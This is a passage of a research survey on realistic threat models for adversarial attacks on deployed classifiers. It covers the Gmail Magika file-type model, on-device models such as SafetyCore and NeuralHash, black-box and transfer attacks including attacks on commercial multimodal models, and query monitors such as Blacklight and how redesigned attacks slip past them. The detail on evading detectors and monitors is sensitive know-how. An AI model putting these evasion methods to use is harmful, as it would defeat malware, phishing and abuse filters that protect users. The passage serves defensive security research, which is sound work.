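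The attacker also has to know who else has been opening which records. An average week's log contained 82,498 accesses. When the attacker could see the whole log, the attack hid the target access 77% of the time and the covering accesses 100% of the time. With partial knowledge, which Eykholt and colleagues define as 30% of the log, or 24,749 accesses, the rates fell to 70% and 25%. They compare those 24,749 accesses with a survey in which physicians saw an average of 20 patients a day. At that rate, a physician who worked all seven days would see 140 patients and would have to work out more than 24,600 other accesses.

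This comparison is rough, because one patient can account for several accesses and the paper that proposed the attack allows for the attacker seeing what colleagues do. But even if the attacker observed ten times as many accesses as Eykholt and colleagues suppose, the attacker would still lack 94% of the required knowledge. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that the attack would need help from technical staff, who could bypass the monitor.

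Eykholt and colleagues present the paper as typical of what the field accepts as a realistic attack. They did not choose it at random, so it cannot show how common such assumptions are. It does illustrate why it is useful to ask what else someone with the assumed access could do.

### Gmail and Magika

Until recently, anyone could compute the exact gradients of a model that helped protect Gmail. The model, Magika, is a neural network that identifies file types. Google used it to sort email attachments and had also published its code and parameters. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied what an attacker could do with it. All of them were at Google or Google DeepMind at the time, and they had the Gmail team's permission.

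Running the most advanced malware scanners on every attachment would be too slow and expensive, so Gmail works in stages. A quick scan looks for signatures of known malware. Magika and some older tools then identify the file's type, and Gmail passes the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another type of file, the PDF may go to a scanner that isn't designed to recognise it. The attacker then doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner, which would be much harder.

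The team suspected that Gmail used the published version of Magika. They sent files through Gmail, found that Gmail's model behaved like the public one, and reported that the two had exactly the same parameters. They could therefore work out the attack on their own machines, without querying Gmail.

A byte cannot change by a small fraction, so the team could not apply the fast gradient sign method directly. They instead adapted greedy coordinate gradient, an existing method for attacking language models. It uses the gradient to estimate which positions in a file matter most, tries different values there, keeps the best change and repeats. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end, and the team also knew which bytes these were because the code was public.

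The first test used ten files of each of the 113 types that Magika recognised, and did not require the altered files to still work. Changing five bytes was enough to fool the model in 90% of cases. The second test covered seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word documents, and changed only bytes that can be altered without breaking the file, such as those in comments. Changing 13 bytes was then enough for a 90% success rate, and with more changes the attack always succeeded.

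These figures are for fooling Magika, and the evidence for Gmail as a whole is one proof of concept. The team chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not detect and altered it to fool Magika and the older file-type tools. They also had to remove the ".pdf" ending from its name, because Gmail appeared to send files with that ending straight to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output. Gmail then delivered the file to a second account the team controlled. A recipient's computer might not be able to open a file without the ending, although the team's example opened on one version of Linux.

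The team next tried to keep Magika public while making the public copy useless for attacking Gmail. Retraining the production model from a different random starting point reduced the success rate at ten bytes from 90% to 35%. But an attacker who trained several surrogate models and looked for changes that fooled all of them could reverse most of that drop. Hiding which bytes the production model read also helped at first, but the success rate rose above 90% again when the attacker used up to 4,096 surrogates, each reading slightly different parts of the file.

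Google eventually deployed a version that scrambles the bytes with a secret key before they reach the model, using one round of the AES encryption algorithm. Against this defence, an attacker with 512 surrogate models trained with other keys succeeded only 20% of the time, even when changing 50 bytes. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. Someone who obtained the key and the new parameters could still compute exact gradients.

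In the intrusion-detection experiment, a day's retraining made old gradients useless against the support vector machine and much less effective against the two neural networks. Against Magika, the attack still worked about a third of the time after retraining, and a more patient attacker did much better. The difference may come from the data, since the intrusion detectors trained on new traffic each day while the Magika models learned from similar collections of files. Retraining makes gradients inexact, but the protection this gives depends on how much the model changes and how hard the attacker tries.

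### Models on customers' devices

Phone makers and app developers increasingly run models on the phone itself, which is faster, works offline and keeps users' data private. It also puts the parameters on hardware the attacker can own. If every phone has the same model, an attacker can use the copy on their own phone to prepare an attack on everyone else's, without breaking into any of them.

In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), of the French company Skyld AI, report finding an unencrypted model among the files of SafetyCore, an Android component, on a Pixel 6 phone. SafetyCore, which Google introduced in November 2024, checks images on the phone for nudity. When it finds any, the Google Messages app blurs the picture and shows a warning.

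They could not compute gradients straight away. Phones generally store models in formats meant only for running them, and SafetyCore's parameters had been rounded to 8-bit whole numbers to save space.

 The rounding is easy to undo approximately, because the file also contains the two numbers needed to reverse it, a scale *s* and an offset *z*. If *q* is the stored whole number, the original parameter was about

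w ≈ s · (q − z).

The team used existing conversion tools to turn the file into an approximate copy of the model from which they could compute gradients. They worked out a suitable loss function from the model's structure and its outputs on test images, then used projected gradient descent to generate adversarial images.

Guyomard and colleagues show three harmless pictures that they altered in this way, all of which Google Messages blurred. For ethical reasons they do not show the more worrying case, an explicit picture that gets through unblurred, but they say the same method produces it. They report no success rate over a larger set of images. They also resized the pictures in advance to the dimensions the model expects and saved them in a lossless format. Lossy compression would have removed part of the alteration. The study therefore shows that outsiders can get this model's gradients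 and use them against the real app, but not how reliably the attack would work after ordinary resizing and compression.

In 2021 Apple planned to use a model called NeuralHash to recognise known images of child sexual abuse. The model turns a picture into a short code, or hash, which is meant to stay the same if someone resizes or recompresses the picture. That August a developer extracted a version of the model from Apple's existing software and published instructions for running it elsewhere. Within days, other people had released code that used the model's gradients to give one picture the hash of an unrelated one. Apple said that the extracted version was not final, and that a second, private hash on its servers would check any matches. Its defence, like Gmail's, therefore relied on a component that outsiders did not have.

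Surveys of apps suggest that models are often easy to extract. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), a large study of mobile apps, found that 41% of apps with machine learning did not protect their models at all, a figure that Apruzzese and colleagues quote. Its researchers also recovered models from 18 of the 29 protected apps they managed to run (62%, although the paper gives 66%). Encrypting the file is not enough to prevent extraction, because the phone has to decrypt the model in memory to use it. Several of the affected apps had more than ten million downloads.

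*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of later work, describes an analysis of more than 200,000 Android apps that extracted 16,500 models. It also covers DeMistify, a tool that extracts models and automatically writes the code needed to run them. DeMistify worked for 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps. Some developers compile a model into machine code, which leaves no model file to find. Another technique in the review recovered 18 common models from compiled code with 99% accuracy, and attacks based on the recovered models reduced the targets' accuracy by an average of 88.65%.

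These counts include many apps and models that nobody would have a reason to attack. A model that adds cartoon ears to a selfie counts as much as one that checks a customer's identity. Extracting a model also doesn't guarantee a successful attack. In a 2026 survey of AI on phones, also titled *SoK*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that many published attacks depend on strong assumptions about how an app uses its model. But they also find existing defences partial and costly. Still, attackers can usually get the parameters of models on phones.

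### Leaks

Parameters can also leak from a company's servers. Eykholt and colleagues discuss Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition to police forces and government agencies. Researchers at the security company SpiderSilk found that a misconfigured server had publicly exposed Clearview's source code and security credentials. An attacker could have used these to download information about the model and then prepare adversarial examples in private, with no limit on the number of attempts.

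The flaw gave attackers an opportunity, but nothing in this account suggests that anyone used it to attack the model. Eykholt and colleagues also point out that the flaw had nothing to do with machine learning. Ordinary security measures would have prevented it.

Their objection to the hospital attack, that someone with such privileged access could bypass the model entirely, applies less well to a leak, because being able to read a file doesn't let someone change the system that uses it. A person who copies a face-recognition model from an exposed server may still have to get past the real one at a police station or border, and the copy would help them do that. Even if the company closes the server within an hour, the copy remains useful until the company replaces the model with a sufficiently different one.

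### Products built on open-weight models

The simplest way for an attacker to get the gradients is to download the model's parameters and compute the gradients from them. Many developers now start from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, instead of training their own. *FlexServe* (2026), a paper on running language models securely on phones, reports that developers are increasingly building small released models such as Llama, Phi-4, Qwen3 and Gemma into their apps. If a product uses one of these models unchanged, an attacker who can identify it can download the exact parameters instead of extracting them from the product.

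Developers often fine-tune a published model before deploying it, which means training it further on data for a particular task. This changes the parameters, so the published model no longer gives an attacker the target's exact gradients, though it is closely related and may serve as a surrogate. The attacker can still get the exact gradients by extracting the fine-tuned model if it ships inside an app, but not if it stays on a server.

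The most direct evidence on what share of products give outsiders this kind of access is a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked them what third parties could access in one of their projects. The model was public in 7.7% of cases and inaccessible in 75.5%. A white-box evasion attack also requires a way to submit inputs, and only 4.1% of respondents, or about 11 people, reported that outsiders had both. Another 34.6% reported that outsiders could submit inputs but not get the model.

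These figures support the view that white-box access is the exception. They probably understate how often attackers can get it, because the survey asked about access that companies allow. A developer may consider a model inaccessible even though a determined customer could extract it from an app, and the answers would not reflect leaks. The survey also counts every project equally, so a model on every Android phone has the same weight as a prototype that three people use. Only about half of the respondents already had models in production.

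The survey data are also out of date, since Grosse and colleagues closed the survey in July 2023, before Phi-4, Qwen3 and Gemma came out. Even then, 48.1% of respondents said they fine-tuned models from third parties. Not all of these models necessarily had public parameters, since a third party may keep its model private and fine-tuning changes the parameters. But the figure suggests that attackers could find a model closely related to the target much more often than the target itself. The share of products that run an unmodified open-weight model today could be well above the 2023 figures, but *FlexServe* gives only the direction of the trend.

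### When gradient access is a realistic assumption

The cases suggest that gradient access is a realistic assumption when the attacker can get a working copy of the model that will process the malicious input, knows how the system prepares that input, and can finish the attack before the owner changes the model or the preparation.

A researcher who assumes gradient access should therefore be able to say how the attacker gets a copy of the model, such as from a download, the attacker's own phone, a leak or an insider. If the only plausible route also gives the attacker control of the system, as in the hospital example, the gradient adds little to the threat. If the owner has fine-tuned or retrained the deployed model, the attacker's copy is only similar to it, so it is a surrogate. A study should then measure how well attacks on the surrogate transfer, instead of treating its gradients as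 exact.

By this rule, the assumption was realistic for Magika in Gmail until Google changed the production model, and it is realistic for SafetyCore. It is unrealistic for a spammer on Facebook or for an outsider facing an intrusion detector that a company has built and retrains itself. For an intrusion detector bought from a vendor, the answer depends on whether customers retrain the model. If the vendor sends every customer the same model, an attacker may be able to buy the product and extract the model, much as they could from a phone. If each customer retrains it on their own traffic, the attacker's copy soon stops matching the one on the victim's network. Researchers therefore have to state in the threat model who holds the parameters and how long they stay current, because neither the word "deployed" nor the type of product settles whether an attacker can get the gradients.

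## Attacks that work without the gradients

An attacker who can change a model's input and see the resulting score can estimate its gradients, even if its parameters are secret. An attacker can also search for an adversarial example without using gradients, or prepare one on a surrogate model. If these methods work well in practice, it matters much less that attackers rarely have white-box access.

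### Estimating the gradient from outside

The most direct method is finite differences. The attacker raises one feature by a small amount *h* and queries the model, then lowers it by *h* and queries again. Dividing the difference in the loss by 2*h* gives that feature's entry in the gradient:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ ( L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h.

Here *eᵢ* is a list of zeros with a 1 in position *i*, so only feature *i* changes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so this two-sided estimate takes 301,056 queries. That gives the gradient at a single point, so an attack with 100 steps would need about 30 million queries. In 2018 the image-recognition company Clarifai charged $2.40 per thousand queries to its nudity detector. At that price, one gradient would cost about $720 and the whole attack about $72,000.

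The attack in *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) estimates the gradient for one small batch of pixels at a time, changes those pixels, and moves on to another batch, starting with the pixels that seem to matter most. It succeeded about as often as one of the best white-box attacks of the time. But attacks of this kind needed millions of queries to make a large image classifier give a particular wrong label.

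Random directions are much cheaper. Instead of changing one feature at a time, the attacker changes all of them at once:

g = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [ F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ) ] · uᵢ.

*F* is the model's score for the label the attacker wants, each *uᵢ* is a random direction, σ is a small step size, and *n* is the number of directions. Each pair of queries measures how steeply the score rises along one direction, and the sum weights each direction by that slope.

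The 1,000-feature spam filter from earlier shows why this helps. Suppose the attacker can make 100 queries. Using them in pairs on single features reveals 50 weights exactly, which is enough to shift the score by 50 × 0.001 = 0.05. Using them in pairs on 50 random directions gives a very noisy estimate of all 1,000 weights. Only about 59% of the estimated signs are right, but moving every feature according to them shifts the score by about 0.18 on average. When the limit is on how far each feature can move, a rough estimate of every weight is more useful than exact knowledge of a few.

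In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) used this estimate in place of the true gradient in projected gradient descent. They tried to make Inception-v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, give a randomly chosen wrong label without changing any pixel value by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the model returned | Success rate | Median queries |
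|---|---|---|
| Scores for every label | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Measuring one two-sided gradient of this network exactly would take 536,406 queries, because its images are slightly larger than 224 by 224. The entire attack using full scores took about 2% of that number. At Clarifai's price, it would have cost less than $30, and the label-only attack about $6,500.

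An attacker who sees only the label has to construct a score. Ilyas and colleagues did this by adding random noise to an image many times and counting how often the model still returned the label they wanted. They also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned scores for only a few top labels, and made it give a wrong label of their choice.

### Searching without a gradient

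Some attacks do not estimate a gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps each change that moves the model's scores towards a misclassification. On photographs, it needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier method. On some standard benchmarks it also beat white-box attacks that follow the exact gradient. This can happen when a defence has made the gradient misleading without removing the model's errors, because a random search does not use the gradient.

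Other methods use only the predicted label. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) explain how most of them work in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*. The attacker starts with the original image and another that the model labels differently. The label changes somewhere on the line between them, and the attacker finds that point by repeatedly halving the interval. Ten queries locate it to within a thousandth of the line's length. The attacker then tilts the line slightly, checks whether the boundary is now closer to the original, and repeats until the change to the image is small enough.

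The original version of this attack, from 2017, needed more than 100,000 queries. In tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, a later version called RayS needed a median of 328 queries to fool the same kind of classifier that Ilyas and colleagues had attacked, without changing any pixel by more than 8/255 (about 0.03). The RayS tests counted any wrong label as a success, which is easier to achieve, so the 328 queries are not directly comparable with the 2.7 million in the table.

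These results weaken the claim that attackers cannot use the methods in the literature because they lack access to gradients. An attacker who uses the Square attack or RayS fits the slogan, since neither computes gradients, but is still using the kind of academic attack that the slogan's supporters consider rare.

### Surrogate models

Query attacks depend on answers from the target model. An attacker can avoid most or all of those queries by preparing the adversarial example on a surrogate model. The example often transfers to the target because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar patterns and make some of the same mistakes.

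The attacker may download a surrogate model, train one on their own data, or train one to imitate the target. Imitation requires querying the target, but the queries can be ordinary inputs rather than many variations on one malicious file. Eykholt and colleagues describe two examples from a collection of case studies kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation.

In the first, researchers at Silent Break Security discovered that Proofpoint, an email security company, was including its spam model's outputs in the headers of the emails it scanned. They sent many emails through the service and recorded the scores. They then trained a surrogate model on this data, attacked it with white-box methods, and designed emails that evaded Proofpoint's own detector.

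Kaspersky, an antivirus company, ran a similar exercise against its own malware detector. Its researchers assumed that the detector ran in the cloud and that customers' machines uploaded only a summary of each suspicious file's features. An attacker could therefore submit the features of many harmless and malicious files, record the verdicts, and train a surrogate model on those features and verdicts. Adversarial examples made using the surrogate evaded the real detector.

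Both attacks show that this method can work against commercial security products. Security researchers carried them out, so they aren't evidence that criminals use it. In both cases, the researchers computed gradients without having the target's parameters.

### Explanations that reveal gradients

Some services also return an explanation with each prediction, so that users can check or contest it. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an image that most affected the result. Many of these maps are computed from the gradient, so returning their raw values reveals much of the information the service's operator meant to hide.

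In a 2026 paper, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday reviewed 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations. For a linear model, a single gradient reveals the whole model apart from a constant. In one experiment they review, an attacker copied a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, whereas an attacker who saw only labels needed 1,000.

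The saving is smaller for harder tasks. Against a larger network that classified small colour photographs, an attacker with gradients still needed 2.5 million queries to build a copy with 81% accuracy, compared with 20 million without them. The saving also depends on the form of the explanation. A map that shows how strongly each input affected the result, but not in which direction, would be useless against the spam filter described earlier, because its weights differ only in sign.

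A counterfactual explanation shows the user a nearby input that would have received a different answer, such as a loan application with a slightly higher income. An attacker who gets one from a detector is close to having an input that evades it. Attackers can also use these examples to train a surrogate. In another of the reviewed studies, a surrogate trained this way agreed with the target on about 93% of inputs after 1,000 queries.

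The studies in the review are about stealing models and private data, so they do not measure how much explanations help with evasion. Turning explanations off does not completely remove the risk, because attackers can approximate them from ordinary predictions. A threat model for any service that explains its answers should still specify what the explanations contain.

### When the surrogate differs from the target

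In many transfer experiments, the surrogate and the target are trained on the same dataset. A real attacker usually doesn't know the target's architecture, its training data, or how common each class was in that data. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, tested how much this matters. They had run into the problem while trying to attack large technology companies' commercial services.

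They trained 72 models on three simple tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. The models differed in architecture (AlexNet, ResNet or VGG), in whether their training images came from Google or Bing, and in class balance, which ranged from an even split to four images of one class for every one of the other. They used each model to make adversarial images, then tried those images on every model trained for the same task. They compared seven published attacks with six simple edits, such as blurring the picture or covering part of it with a black square. In total they ran almost 13,000 tests.

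Matching the surrogate's architecture to the target's mattered most. The published attacks did much better with a match, and most of them rarely succeeded without one. The best was a version of the fast gradient sign method designed for transfer. On the task of telling men from women, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time in four of the eight combinations of matching and mismatched conditions.

The effect of class balance depended on which class the attacker wanted to disguise. When the target had trained on four times as many women as men, the best attack reliably made it misclassify men, whatever the balance in the surrogate's data, but making it misclassify women was very difficult. This could help attackers in security, who want to disguise malicious examples, because those are often much rarer than harmless ones. The data source had a less consistent effect. Success rates were nearly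 the same in both directions for cats and dogs, but for men and women the attacks worked better against models trained on Google's images.

The simple edits outperformed the published attacks in 261 of 1,008 comparisons, or about a quarter. They did so most often when the architectures differed. Since an attacker usually cannot check whether the architectures match, this somewhat supports the claim that attackers often do just as well with crude methods. However, the experiment allowed quite visible changes, and the most effective edit, the black square, altered the picture the most.

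Alecci and colleagues describe their tasks as somewhat toy-like, and each had only two classes. They also made each adversarial image using a single surrogate. An attacker can instead look for a change that fools several surrogates, which is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one model. This approach revived the attack on Gmail's file-type model after retraining had weakened it.

Several newer studies use this approach against commercial multimodal models, which take images as well as text. *ADVEDM* (2025) optimised changes to 100 photographs on four publicly available image models, then tested the altered photographs on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. Its two attacks succeeded roughly 20% and 30% less than when the attacker had partial knowledge of the target, but they still often worked. They could change each pixel value by at most 16/255, twice the limit in the RayS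 test above.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, report success rates of up to 93% without querying the final target. They argue that a surrogate's gradients may emphasise different parts of an image from those the target relies on. Their attack therefore uses a multimodal model's answers to find where changes to the image are most likely to mislead, and a group of surrogates to work out the changes.

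Commercial models are clearly vulnerable to transfer attacks, and the poor results across architectures in the 2023 experiment do not carry over to every modern attack. But "up to 93%" is a best case, and an attacker with no feedback cannot tell in advance whether the success rate against a particular target will come close to it. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) tested transfer to leading multimodal models and cautions that its success rates apply only to the models and settings it tested. Companies also update the models behind their services, so the same attack may give a different result later. And fooling a model through its public interface is easier than getting past a system like Facebook's, where the account and its behaviour also have to look legitimate.

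### Catching the attacker's queries

A query attack sends many slightly different versions of the same input, which ordinary users rarely do. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed that the defender keep a record of recent queries and raise an alarm when too many are alike, rather than judge whether each input is adversarial on its own.

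Their detector kept a separate record for each account, so an attacker could evade it by spreading queries over several accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) describes a monitor that keeps one record for all users. It reduces each query to a set of short codes and rejects any query that shares too many codes with an earlier one. In its designers' tests, none of the standard query attacks succeeded.

Eykholt and colleagues used their own version of Blacklight to show how much a defender gains from watching queries. They trained two classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained one normally and the other with adversarial training, which adds correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training data. They attacked both with projected gradient descent and the Square attack, using a perturbation budget of 8/255.

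Without a monitor, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 93.07% to 2.25% under projected gradient descent, but only to 42.67% under the Square attack. At this level of effort, having the gradient made a large difference. The researchers then ran 100 trials of each attack, letting the attacker keep trying until either the model made a mistake or the monitor raised an alarm.

| Model | Attack | Accuracy under attack, no monitor | Attacks caught by the monitor, out of 100 |
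|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Projected gradient descent | 2.25% | 59 |
| Ordinary training | Square attack | 42.67% | 76 |
| Adversarial training | Projected gradient descent | 51.59% | 93 |
| Adversarial training | Square attack | 81.32% | 87 |

The monitor and adversarial training worked well together because the training made the model harder to fool at the first attempt, and the monitor usually caught the attacker soon afterwards. Without the monitor, both attacks eventually succeeded in all 100 trials against both models. The adversarially trained model's failure is surprising, since it had withstood projected gradient descent on about half of the images. The repeated attempts may have let the total change grow beyond the original budget.

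The figure of 93 applies to an attacker who has white-box access to the target but performs every step of the attack through the monitored service. Someone with a private copy of the model would instead compute the gradients on their own computer and send only the finished image, so the monitor would have nothing to compare it with. For this attacker, the relevant figure is the accuracy without a monitor, which is 51.59% for the adversarially trained model and 2.25% for the ordinary one. The figure of 87 is more informative, because an attacker using the Square attack has to send queries to the target.

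Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring does not stop someone who trains a surrogate with harmless-looking queries and then attacks it offline. But *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) notes that some methods of copying a model also send near-duplicate queries, so a monitor might notice them. Training a surrogate on varied, ordinary inputs would be much harder to spot.

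Eykholt and colleagues also simulated an attacker who tried to evade the monitor by sending unrelated, harmless images between the steps of the attack. With 35 rounds of these images between steps, projected gradient descent succeeded in 25 of 100 trials and the Square attack in 23, up from 7 and 13 with none. They say the attacks nearly always worked with longer gaps, because their monitor stored only the last 50 queries. A real service could keep a much longer record.

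Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, redesigned six query attacks to avoid setting off such monitors. For every combination of monitor and dataset they tried, at least one redesigned attack succeeded at least 99% of the time, often where the original version had never worked. The extra queries would have cost from under $1 to about $18 at typical commercial prices. The original attacks worked against a monitor that banned accounts, but the attacker needed between 2 and 21 accounts.

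Eykholt and colleagues argue that a monitor helps a defender even if attackers can beat it. The attacker doesn't know the monitor's settings and may trigger an alarm while working them out. The company can then tighten its limits, block accounts or investigate. Estimates based on the price of queries leave out these consequences. But the defender benefits only if somebody acts on the alarms, and a monitor that just rejects similar queries lets the attacker try again.

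Making the monitor stricter also causes more false alarms. Eykholt and colleagues found no false alarms when they ran Blacklight on more than 130,000 ordinary photographs and voice commands. Feng and colleagues found that a stricter threshold raised the false alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, which would mean 9,000 false alarms a day instead of 2,000 on a service with a million daily queries. Every redesigned attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time against the stricter threshold. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that some legitimate customers send nearly identical inputs all day, such as stills from a security camera.

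Results also vary between types of data. In tests on malware detectors, *MalProtect* (2023) found that a query attack got past earlier monitors at least 60% of the time in most cases, but got past the paper's own monitor at most about 18% of the time. The attack chose at random which features to change, so this test does not show how well MalProtect would resist an attacker who adapted to it.

### The cost of flagged queries

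Even without such a monitor, a site may ban a user who submits prohibited images, as Gilmer and colleagues had pointed out, whereas harmless uploads carry little risk. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore argue that the usual measure of a query attack, its total number of queries, misses most of the cost. They propose

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where *Q*_total is the number of queries, *c*₀ is the small cost of any query, *Q*_flagged is the number that the model classifies as bad, and *c*_flagged is the much larger extra cost of each of those. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, they estimate that a flagged query costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

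They counted both kinds of query for several label-only attacks on a standard image classifier, treating the image's original label as the flagged one. The two groups in the table measure the size of the change differently, so their query counts are not directly comparable.

| Measure of change | Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (Euclidean) distance | Boundary | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
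| Overall (Euclidean) distance | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| Largest change to any value | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| Largest change to any value | RayS | 328 | 244 (74%) |

At least half of the queries were flagged in every case, because the attacks locate the boundary by testing points on both sides of it, and the model classifies every point on the wrong side as bad.

The team then redesigned the attacks to approach the boundary from the safe side in small steps, which uses more queries but crosses it less often. They tested this on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. The original RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of which were flagged, while the redesigned version needed 311, with 79 flagged. The detector was harder to fool than the team's own models. The changes to the pictures were visible but did not hide what they showed.

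The detector's owner expects customers to submit sexual images and does not penalise them. To estimate how many accounts an attacker would need on a social network, the team borrowed a rule from Facebook's owner, Meta, which restricts an account for a day after seven violations. If the attacker abandons each account at that point, the original attack would use up 25 accounts and the redesigned one 12. An organised spammer who buys accounts in bulk could afford that, but it is a lot of trouble for one picture. Eykholt and colleagues point out that even the improved attacks can produce enough flagged queries to alert a defender.

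The redesign worked less well for attacks that try to keep the overall change to the input small. The stealthiest of these sent hundreds of times as many queries in total, and the researchers doubt they would be worth using against a real system.

Transfer attacks avoid the problem because the attacker can prepare the example without querying the target. But if the attacker trains the surrogate on the target's answers, the training data has to include bad examples as well as good ones, and the target will flag many of the bad ones. An attacker can also combine the two approaches by preparing an example on a surrogate and querying the target only to correct it. The better the surrogate matches the target, the fewer flagged queries the correction is likely to take.

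## What attackers have been seen to do

Security researchers have shown that criminals could attack commercial models using surrogate models and queries. The evidence on whether criminals do so comes from samples of malicious web pages and images, contests, and the few frauds that victims or investigators have described publicly.

### Phishing pages that confused a detector

Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. In August 2022 it held more than 1,600 reports, of which two matched "evasion" and six matched "adversarial machine learning". This is weak evidence, because a news report can describe an attack on a model without using either phrase.

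Better evidence comes from a security company's phishing detector. It combines several image classifiers that analyze a screenshot of a web page, with tasks such as identifying logos, comparing the page's appearance with known sites, and finding login forms. The detector gives the page a score for how likely it is to be phishing. If the score is neither clearly high nor clearly low, an analyst looks at the page, and the company uses the analyst's answer to improve the system.

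The team considered only pages imitating the 40 sites that phishers targeted most in July 2022. The detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and gave 9,174 of them uncertain scores. Two of the researchers checked the screenshots for possible adversarial examples and stopped at 100 candidates, after about 4,600 pages. The pages they rejected were unlike the detector's training data, for example because a company had a new logo or, like Netflix, kept changing its background.

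They then examined the 100 candidates for the cause of the uncertain score.

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in an altered style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| Company name left out | 16 |
| Logo left out | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Overlapping forms or a grid of images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login wording, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
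| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages used several tactics. Many of the tactics stop software from reading the text in an image, as phishers have done for decades. Six pages left out both the logo and the company name.

This is good evidence that phishers use simple tricks and that the tricks have some effect on a commercial detector. It is much weaker evidence about gradients, because of how the team chose the pages. An uncertain score sends a page to an analyst, which is at best a partial success for the phisher. A page that fully evaded the detector would have got a low score and never entered the sample, so the most successful gradient attacks were the least likely to appear. The team also chose its candidates by eye, which is a poor way to find changes designed to be invisible.

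Apruzzese and colleagues have published the 100 screenshots, so others can check their judgements. Their conclusion was cautious, but later accounts sometimes state it more definitely. Eykholt and colleagues, for example, cite the study as showing that none of the pages used an existing adversarial attack.

### Two evasion contests

Contests show in more detail how skilled people attack a detector, because the organisers know the rules, the targets and the results. In 2021 a group of companies ran one on phishing. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to rewrite the HTML so that each page looked the same in a browser but got a phishing probability below 0.1 from all seven detectors. They could not see inside the detectors, but they could submit pages and get the probabilities back. They earned a point each time a page evaded a detector, and the number of queries broke ties.

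Four teams got all 70 points.

| Place | Queries | Last submission | How they worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Day 42 | Two Kaspersky scientists with detailed knowledge of HTML |
| 2 | 343 | Day 41 | First submission on day 31 |
| 3 | 608 | Day 12 | One person, also relying on knowledge of HTML |
| 4 | 9,982 | Day 42 | Probably automated |

The effort an attack takes is usually measured by its number of queries. The winners made the fewest, 47% fewer than the third-placed contestant and 97% fewer than the fourth-placed team. But the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished within 12 days, while the winners were two people who took the full 42. Nobody recorded the hours worked, but the fourth-placed team, which made by far the most queries, may have done the least work by hand.

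The public leaderboard also affected the result. From day 12 everyone knew that winning would take fewer than 608 queries. The winners later said they had considered building surrogate models but dropped the idea when they saw that the leader had used only 343 queries. Apruzzese and colleagues find this account hard to believe because the score of 343 appeared on day 41, only seven hours before the winners submitted nine pages that evaded every detector.

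Whatever the winners' reasons, the scoring rule discouraged contestants from building a surrogate, since that takes many queries. The contest shows that people who know HTML well can beat such detectors without gradients. It doesn't show what they would do if they could make queries without penalty, as a criminal with a copy of the product often can.

In a 2020 malware contest, defenders submitted detectors that had to catch at least 90% of malware, raise false alarms on at most 1% of harmless files, and answer within five seconds. Attackers then received 50 malicious Windows programs and tried to get them past the detectors while keeping the programs working. They could see only the probability that each detector gave to a file.

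The winning defence combined signatures of known malware, a machine-learning model, and a layer for detecting repeated queries by attackers. It stopped 77% of the malware submitted in the attack phase. The winning attackers still got all 50 programs past every detector, including this one, by embedding each malicious program inside another program. They reported that this simple step removed most of the models' ability to detect malware.

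Criminals already use a similar method. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* points out that criminals can hide malware from antivirus products with "packers", widely available tools that disguise a program's contents. Commercial products may have defences that the contest's detectors lacked, such as monitoring programs as they run. Even so, both contests support the claim that attackers often need no gradients, but they provide little evidence about what criminals do, because most entrants to the phishing contest were security enthusiasts and the organisers set the rules.

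### Altered images in illicit advertising

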